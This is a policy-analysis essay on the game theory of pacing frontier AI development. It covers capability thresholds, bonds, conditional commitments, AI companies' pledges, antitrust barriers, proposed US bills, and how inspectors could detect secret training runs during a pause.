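- **High trust.** Above 17%, stopping first can be worth the risk. If each puts the chance at 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing for ever.

These percentages are low because the example is dangerous. Racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in every unit of time, and stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If less were at stake, the firms would need more trust.

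Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. With faster news, a firm loses less by stopping first, but it also loses less by racing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait like this, neither stops. If each firm sees an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop, stopping together is an equilibrium as long as news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. With an average delay between about 0.56 and 2.3, both firms race until disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a plan for everyone to stop on the same day fail, while a large one could make that plan unnecessary.

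The two papers differ most in what a firm risks by moving first. In the first model, where speeds are reversible, a leader could test its rival at a cost of about 0.005 of profit, but a firm that stops for good cannot recover if its rival carries on. This is a strong argument for starting an agreement with pauses the parties can end.

### Turning the models into an agreement

**Capability thresholds** are the most direct way to divide the race. The parties agree on a series of test results and pause at each one until safety work has caught up. Each step should be small enough that a party would gain little by skipping the pause. That gain may have little to do with how much computing power the step uses.

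Thresholds fail if capability jumps past several of them in a single training run. The jump may also be much larger in some skills than in others, as it was with Claude Mythos Preview, so that a general score would not show it. Warning signs would include a series of models that beat their developers' forecasts by growing margins, or a skill that improves much faster than the rest, especially the ability to do AI research. If either appeared, the parties could place the thresholds closer together, or require a pause partway through a training run as well as at the end.

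**Scheduled reviews** divide the race by time, which is easier to write down and harder to argue about. But a quarterly review divides a five-year race into 20 steps and a one-year race into four. By Friedman and Oprea's formula, with the first table's payoffs, cooperation would drop from 82% of the time to 12%. The formula was fitted to students, so it isn't a reliable forecast for governments, but the example shows that a schedule that looks frequent can leave very few steps in a short race. Reviews could instead follow progress, with one due after each agreed increase in computing power or test scores. It would be a warning sign if models began to change more between reviews.

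**Reversible pauses** let a party test a rival's intentions without giving up much, and they preserve the threat to race. But they also let a party prepare for a sprint. A developer that stops training but keeps buying chips and improving its methods may be able to take several steps at once when it restarts. Data centres that keep growing during a pause would suggest this, although a developer might also need them to serve customers. An agreement could cover the growth of computing power as well as training, or let developers restart only at a limited speed. A pause in training also does nothing about the danger from systems already in use, which in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lasts until safety catches up.

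**Matched steps** make each party's next concession depend on the other's last one. This works only if a rival knows that a concession has happened. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was undisclosed, so rivals could not respond at the time with a pause of their own. Steps that look equal may also burden one side much more than the other. A warning sign would be a growing dispute over whether the last concession counted, or a party that takes a little longer to deliver each step.

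Matching is hardest when one side is far ahead. Under the pacing strategy, the leader gives up its lead by waiting for the follower to catch up. In the example with a danger of 0.9, waiting from the start is worse for the leader than racing for ever if its lead is above about 0.29, the level at which it earns 2.4 times as much as its rival. Roussel and colleagues found that a leader has more reason to pause than a laggard does, but the leader they consider remains the likely winner after pausing. An agreement could slow both sides while preserving part of the lead, though the follower would then need something else in return. If the leader keeps raising the lead it says it needs before it can slow down, the parties are probably moving out of the range in which waiting is better than racing.

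**A large final step** can defeat all four designs. Suppose that in the exchange between A and B, the first nine swaps together cover one unit and the last covers the other nine. A side that cooperates until the last swap can still gain 9 by cheating on it, almost as much as in the undivided deal. *How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict*, a 2009 article on a bargaining theorem, describes a similar limit: a series of small concessions can prevent conflict if the indivisible part is small enough. If one training run could produce a system that settles the race, the earlier steps may build trust, but they can't deter cheating on that run.

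Developers may be able to divide even that run. They could stop it at agreed points, or first allow the finished system to do only a few kinds of work. Neither measure helps if a developer can take the unfinished model and continue in secret. The clearest warning would be officials or company leaders starting to say that one particular model, rather than a period of years, will decide who wins. At that point the parties need another way to hold each other to the agreement, and it must be in place before the run begins.

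## Binding the parties before they choose

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back doesn't restrain anyone unless breaking it carries a penalty. Under the first table's payoffs, A gets 5 by racing rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races, so A gains by racing whether or not it believes B's promise.

It does not help either if A really binds itself, say by dismantling its data centres in public. B would still get 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it would race and A would get 0. To change B's choice, A needs a device that alters B's payoffs too.

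### A deposit that a cheat loses

The simplest such device is a bond. Before choosing, each side deposits something valuable with a third party, who returns it only if the depositor holds back. The table shows A's payoff with bonds of different sizes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races, no bond** | 5 | 1 |
| **A races, bond of 1.5** | 3.5 | −0.5 |
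| **A races, bond of 2.5** | 2.5 | −1.5 |

If the bond is larger than 2, A and B each do better by holding back, whatever the other does. If both comply, they get their deposits back, so the bond costs them only the use of the money in the meantime.

A bond that is too small can do harm. With a bond of 1.5, A still does better by racing if its rival is cautious (3.5 rather than 3), but does better by holding back if its rival races (0 rather than −0.5). This is a game of chicken, in which each side does best by convincing the other that it will race no matter what.

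The deposits need a holder that neither side controls, because neither China nor the United States would leave its deposit in a bank in the other's country. The holder should not profit from forfeited deposits, because it would then have a motive to find breaches that never happened. Paying them to the injured side would give that side the same motive.

The injured side must also be able to prove a breach to the holder, which is harder than learning of it from a spy. If the chance of proof is one half, the bond has to exceed 4 instead of 2, and if the chance is one in ten, it has to exceed 20.

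The hardest requirement is that the bond must still matter to whoever wins. If winning made a side so rich that it valued its deposit at a tenth as much as before, the bond would have to exceed 20 even if cheating were certain to be proved. Companies could hardly raise such sums. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a total market of $30 trillion. A deposit that a company could afford today would not deter it if it expected racing to bring in even 1 per cent of that, or $300 billion, in extra business. A penalty that took effect before the cheat had won, such as losing its supply of chips, would deter it more.

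### When survival is at stake

Money may matter even less to governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and Russia went on fighting. This suggests that a financial loss counts for little with a government that thinks its vital interests are at stake, though the reserves were not a bond, since nobody had agreed on terms beforehand.

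If states put survival first, as Katzke and Futerman assume, no bond can match what a state expects to lose by coming second, so a bond can't make governments keep an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma. But in the stag hunt they describe, a state needs assurance that its rival will cooperate, not a large penalty, and they would provide that assurance through verification.

A modest bond can provide some assurance too. In RAND's numbers, restraint was the better choice when $qc$ exceeded 16, where $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back and $c$ is the shared harm from racing. A bond worth $b$ to the country changes the condition to

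$$qc+b>16.$$

At $c=25$, a country without a bond needs to be 64% confident that its rival will hold back before it holds back too. A bond of 4 lowers this threshold to 48%, and a bond of 8 lowers it to 32%. The rival has also posted a bond, which should make it easier to trust. At $c=10$, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the bond has to exceed 6 for the country to hold back, even if it is certain that its rival will.

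### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose A and B draw up a contract that requires both to hold back, sets a penalty large enough to deter cheating, and takes effect only once both have signed. If only A signs, both race as they would have anyway, so signing can't leave A worse off.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a pure form of this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses whether to hold back or race. The simplest cooperative program holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and races otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If only one does, the other player faces a racing rival and gets at most 1.

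Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that programs that hold back only against exact copies of themselves are fragile, since any difference between two of them makes both race. They describe a sturdier program that holds back 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the 1% chance eventually ends the chain and both hold back. A player who always races against this program gets 5 in the 1% of cases where it holds back and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04.

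Laws, like submitted programs, are public texts that can refer to each other, and the same kind of circularity can arise. If two countries each passed a law to take effect when the other's was in force, both laws could remain inactive forever without either country breaking its word. It would be better for each law to take effect once the other legislature had passed its own, because the second vote would then bring both into force.

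*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) addresses the circularity in general terms. It proves that in two-player games, voluntary conditional commitments can produce any attainable pattern of payoffs in which each side gets at least what it could secure by itself. The folk theorem for repeated games allows much the same range, but here a single round is enough. As in repeated games, many of the possible bargains are poor or lopsided. In the first table's game, for example, A could get 1.2 and B 4.2 if A always held back and B raced 60% of the time. The two sides can therefore still fail to agree because each holds out for a better bargain. The theorem also assumes that neither side can break a commitment once made, which is the condition governments find hardest to meet.

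Promises of payment are a less reliable way to secure cooperation, even when the parties can't break them. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Jackson and Wilkie let each player separately announce what it would pay the other, depending on what both did. Suppose A and B each offer the other 2.1 for holding back. Both then hold back, the payments cancel and each gets 3. But B can do better by promising A 100 if B itself holds back, which commits B to racing, and 1.1 if A holds back while B races. A then holds back, because it gets 1.1 by doing so and only 1 by racing, and B gets 3.9 after paying A, instead of 3.

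A could try the same kind of offer, so the bargain that gives each side 3 isn't stable. The equivalent in the AI race would be a leader paying its rival to stay behind while the leader kept racing. A joint contract prevents this only if neither side can make such offers outside it.

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies' promises differ in whether they depend on what rivals do and whether an outsider can enforce them. The table classifies the main ones, along with two statements that are not quite promises.

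| Statement | When it applies | Outside enforcer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, 2018** | A safety-conscious rival nears AGI | None | Conditional |
| **Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023** | Safety measures fall behind | None | Unilateral |
| **Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, January 2026** | Every competitor pauses | None | Conditional, but only a preference |
| **Employees' statement, July 2026** | No trigger | None | A request to government |
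| **Anthropic's access for evaluators, September 2026** | At all times | None | Unilateral, then matched by OpenAI |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026** | After training each new frontier model | None | Unilateral |
| **OpenAI's restructuring agreements, 2025** | Every safety decision | State attorneys general | Binding |

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But a rival triggers the promise by getting ahead rather than by holding back, so two companies with the same clause could race until one of them was nearly there. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the rival qualified. OpenAI left the clause out of a new statement of principles in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026), although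 the charter was still on its website in June. The charter sets no penalty for abandoning the clause.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures, whatever its rivals were doing. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would now delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The change is unsurprising, because a company that keeps an unconditional promise while its rivals race gets the payoff of 0.

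The remarks at Davos came closest to a conditional commitment, but Hassabis and Amodei named no trigger, length or list of competitors. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A pause that everybody joined would answer only the first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. A rival would need to know this before offering him a matching promise.

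The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), commits its signatories to nothing. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) stresses that the statement asks only for tools to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could help in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

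A step that one company takes alone can spread to its rivals if it requires little sacrifice. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, regardless of what rivals did. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. By mid-November four outside groups were starting work at OpenAI, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But letting evaluators in slows a company much less than delaying a model would.

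On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI had begun an undisclosed training pause three days earlier, so he could have told rivals about a step it had already taken instead of making another promise.

Anthropic's newest commitment gives a rough measure of how much further a company might go if its rivals had to follow. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Fear of falling behind probably explains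 some of the difference, but Anthropic also calls its 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the rule Amodei recommends.

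OpenAI's restructuring agreements with state attorneys general are the only item in the table that an outsider can enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the agreements, explains that the company must consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit that oversees the company can also require it to reduce risks. These terms govern how OpenAI makes decisions but don't set how fast it develops AI, and its directors could conclude that the mission requires them to race.

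### Why the companies don't sign a contract

A contract with penalties would be firmer than any of these statements, but competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between leading companies to delay their products is an obvious target. Courts don't enforce illegal contracts, so the companies could be prosecuted over an agreement that didn't bind them. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

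Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. Regulators have also pursued companies for agreeing to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over technology to clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers were holding back technology that protected the public, so AI companies that held back dangerous technology might fare better in court, but they would still be taking a risk. An agreement on common safety tests would probably carry less legal risk than one on the pace of development.

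American companies can legally lobby together for a law that slows them all, which helps explain why they address so many of their appeals to the government. Congress could also exempt a pacing agreement from competition law. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that act under certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements, and officials used it to coordinate medical supplies in 2020. Nobody has tested whether the Act could cover an agreement to slow AI research.

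### How competition changes the value of a commitment

In a prisoner's dilemma with only two speeds, one company's commitment has no effect on what the other does. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead let companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and found that leading by example can work. If one company credibly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is a poor way to make that commitment credible.

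In this model, adding companies makes the race more dangerous because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Each would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. Companies in that position have little reason to stop alone and the most to gain from a rule that stops them all.

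Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, but above the critical number of companies they make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three companies. Mergers would reduce the pressure to race, but they would also concentrate control of AI, which competition law exists partly to prevent.

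*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three causes of the rush to develop AI: companies compete with one another, they discount the future, and part of the danger they create falls on others. An agreement between companies can reduce the competition, but it gives them no reason to care about harm to people outside the industry, whereas liability or regulation could give them one.

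### Binding every company by law

A law can do what a bond does without requiring a deposit. The state acts as the holder, and no company can opt out. The state can also order a company to stop training or using a model. Such an order can work even when winning is worth more than the fine, because it takes away the prize, but only if the authorities learn of the model in time and can still make its owner obey.

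Existing state laws are much weaker. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company chooses what to promise. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy, so California can't necessarily enforce the promises in that policy. Amodei, who supported SB 53 and similar laws in other states, now wants to go beyond transparency and regulate AI the way aviation authorities regulate aircraft.

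Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the Anthropic CEO's proposals for companies at or near the frontier. These companies would assess risks when they start training a model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. They would submit to outside audits and admit embedded evaluators. The authorities could block training or use if a model posed unacceptable risks or fell short of the safety standard for its abilities. A proposed 60-to-90-day wait, which the regulator could extend, comes closest to a true pacing rule because it would limit how quickly one generation of models can help build the next.

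The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers, who would find compliance harder to afford. Karpf adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the rules would fail to reduce the danger. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, self-interested companies may support regulation because it frees them from matching reckless rivals, and companies that gain from a rule have less reason to undermine it. The cartel objection is a good reason to exempt small developers and to keep the industry from writing the standards.

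*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies would know that the regulator could stop a model, but would have less idea beforehand of what would make it do so.
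- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would reduce the commercial reward for rushing, but a company could still gain a decisive lead with a model that it used only internally.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to a pacing law.

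Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AGI were two years away on average, with the same chance of arriving each month, it would be slightly more likely than not to arrive before they started.

None of these bills would bind a developer in China. Congress could make limits on American companies depend on matching limits there, so that American companies wouldn't lose their lead by obeying the law. But that condition would be useful only if each government could tell whether the other's companies were following the limits.

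## Detecting a secret advance in time to answer it

A breakout decides the race only if the other side doesn't respond. If monitoring reveals the breakout early enough for that side to restart its own programme, the cheat gets an ordinary race instead of a victory. Monitoring can therefore allow a second move, which a one-shot race otherwise lacks, even between governments that never expect to bargain again.

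### Enough time to respond

Finding out is not enough by itself. In 1989 a US government assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation matters and from having a countermeasure ready in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model of an AI pause around the timing of the countermeasure. Suppose detection takes $D$ months, restarting takes $\ell$ months, and the cheat needs $T$ months to catch up with the rival it has deceived. The agreement is safe only if

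$$D+\ell<T.$$

In the main example, a leader and a follower both stop work on more capable AI and continue their safety research. The follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, because at first 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower secretly resumes work, a leader that needs two months to restart can do so before the follower catches up if it detects the breakout in eight months, but not if detection takes 11.

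Giving the pause an end date also helps. If only four months remain, the leader will restart before a secret 12-month sprint can succeed, even if it hasn't detected the sprint.

### The least monitoring that deters

Gan gives both countries the same four payoffs.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **It breaks out and the rival does not answer** | 3.2 |
| **Both pause** | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 1.0 |
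| **It waits while the rival advances** | 0.6 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint, for example, is worth $0.9\times 3-0.2=2.5$ to each country. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control.

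Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now let $m$ be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a breakout, in findings per month, and let $w$ be the response window in months. The chance that a breakout goes unnoticed for the whole window is $e^{-mw}$. If the victim finds out in time, it restarts, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. Cheating doesn't pay if

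$$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})\le 2.5,$$

which simplifies to $e^{-mw}\le 1.5/2.2$, or

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w}\approx\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

With a window of 12 months, $m$ has to be at least 0.0319, roughly a 3% chance of discovery each month. That gives a 32% chance of detection within the window.

Such a low chance is enough because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. Success raises its payoff by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2, while detection lowers it by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0. At a 32% chance of detection, the expected gain and the expected loss are both about 0.48.

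The other 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed. Deterrence at this level works only on a government whose view of the payoffs matches the model. It gives little protection against a government that overrates its ability to hide, or against a faction that acts without its government's approval. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the countries will accept. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, whether or not it cheats, so the minimum $m$ lowers it by 0.86 at the start. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an $m$ above $1.5/27$, about 0.056. Even at that level, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time.

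A bigger prize requires more monitoring, and people who think the race is one-shot expect the winner to gain enormously. If an unanswered breakout were worth more than about 3.9, instead of the assumed 3.2, an agreement could not begin at the assumed cost of monitoring. If it were worth 25, ten times as much as mutual restraint, the chance of detection would have to be 94%. An agreement could still be possible then, but only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of what is assumed or the parties had a harsher punishment than a return to racing.

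Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any level of monitoring. A country whose rival is secretly advancing gets 1.0 if it advances too. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 otherwise. Monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which trust still matters. At the minimum level, a country gains by pausing only if it is certain that its rival will pause too. At the highest level both will pay for, it needs to be only about 36% confident, but monitoring then costs it everything it gains from the agreement.

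### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The countries can keep installing chips during a pause on training. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a breakout that starts later can use more chips and closes the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring (findings per month) | Its cost to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
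|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for inspectors, even though inspectors could still deter cheating. This happens at month 18.9, when the window drops below $0.383\times 27/1.5$, or 6.89 months. A treaty that promised detection within ten months would fail even earlier, because from month 12 a breakout takes only 8.6 months.

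The date depends heavily on the terms:

| Terms | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Main example** | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| **Matched safety research** | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring at half the cost** | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring at twice the cost** | 13.79 | Never starts |
| **One month needed to restart** | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| **Two months needed to restart** | 8.89 | 10.9 |

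Under matched safety research, the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors check. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game falls by the same proportion, cooperation is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and each side will pay more to prevent it. If monitoring also costs half as much, cooperation can hold until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout.

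The last two rows show why slow governments are a problem. Each month spent restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, so a laboratory might have to keep its staff and equipment ready to race throughout the pause, and that readiness would also help it cheat.

Agreements between close rivals are harder. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the assumed cost an agreement could never start. China is weaker than that follower but stronger than the one in the main example, whose own research is worth about 1.7% of the leader's computing power. The comparable figure for China is about 6% if American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. In Gan's closest case, the window starts at 9.1 months and cooperation lasts only to month 8.

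Gan also derives only the follower's window and assumes the leader's stays at 12 months. If the leader's window shrinks as its computing power grows, the main example can end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Catching up may not mean winning, either. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The game therefore applies only if a country can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

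Finally, the threat to restart the race is credible only if racing is not too dangerous. In Gan's simulation, an immediate race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would still prefer to wait, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. A pause may therefore need some other protection in its first months.

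### What inspectors could check

Gan's model takes the rate of detection as given. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to detect a breach: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If all six worked independently, each would need to uncover a breach only once in about 16 years of cheating, on average, for their combined rate to reach the minimum at the start of the pause. But a single trick can defeat several methods at once, as unregistered chips would escape the first three.

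Counting chips therefore comes first. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to trace because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

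The industry has begun to track chips for commercial and export-control reasons. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks which chips they have and where. It covers just over 100,000 processors, about half a per cent of the total Epoch AI counted. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks more widely. The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that a congressman said Nvidia had privately told him it could comply. The checks would locate a diverted chip but could not switch it off.

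Inspectors could start work in known data centres as soon as governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Timing how long a chip's signals take to reach servers around the world could also reveal its location, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake those signals.

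Inspectors need to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could re-run some of the logged jobs on computers that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run. If a site with 10,000 chips accounts for 99% of its chip-hours, the remaining 1% is equivalent to 100 chips running continuously. Software can also recognise training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It has reached 95% accuracy where operators cooperate, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

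Hardware-enabled guarantees would automate much of this. A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, would monitor the chip and either report its activity or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply one such processor and have the device lock itself if the two disagreed, so that neither bloc would have to trust the other's factory. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been doctored, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance would rise to 95% with 3,000 doctored devices but fall to about 10% with 100. Sampling therefore works better against a large secret training run than against the theft of a finished model, which may take only one doctored device.

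Ansari cites a development time of 18 months to four years for such hardware, followed by about four more years for the chips to spread. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and informants.

### What is hard to see

Small hidden sites are the main gap in physical detection. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten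 add that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a state tried to hide it.

Whether a site with 10,000 H100s matters depends on the treaty's limit. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. At typical efficiency, the site would pass the lower limit in about three days but would need around eight years to pass the higher one. A strict treaty is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one. But better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous system requires, so a loose limit may not stay safe for long.

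Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s. A secret team could therefore make progress on equipment that inspectors are unlikely to find. Such progress would shorten the response window, just as extra chips would. In Gan's model, if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

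Ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger and more visible site. The people are also easier to watch than the ideas. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and suggests interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. These methods appeal to people's consciences and their wish to protect their families, so they will be much less effective if AI programs running on a few chips take over the research.

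Evidence from such sources will often be ambiguous, whereas Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. A 1% monthly chance of a false alarm adds up to a 30% chance over a 36-month pause, and a false alarm could restart the race between two countries that had both kept their word. Governments could confirm each report before acting, but two months of checking would end cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Short-notice inspections would be the quickest way to confirm a report. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections that the inspected country can't refuse, though no member has ever done so.

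### Secrets that inspections expose

Governments may also refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected side. For some weapons, no level of inspection does both. A visit that confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base.

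"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" finds that inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement can also threaten the security of the state being inspected. It finds this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness, while France wouldn't accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections only where they revealed little.

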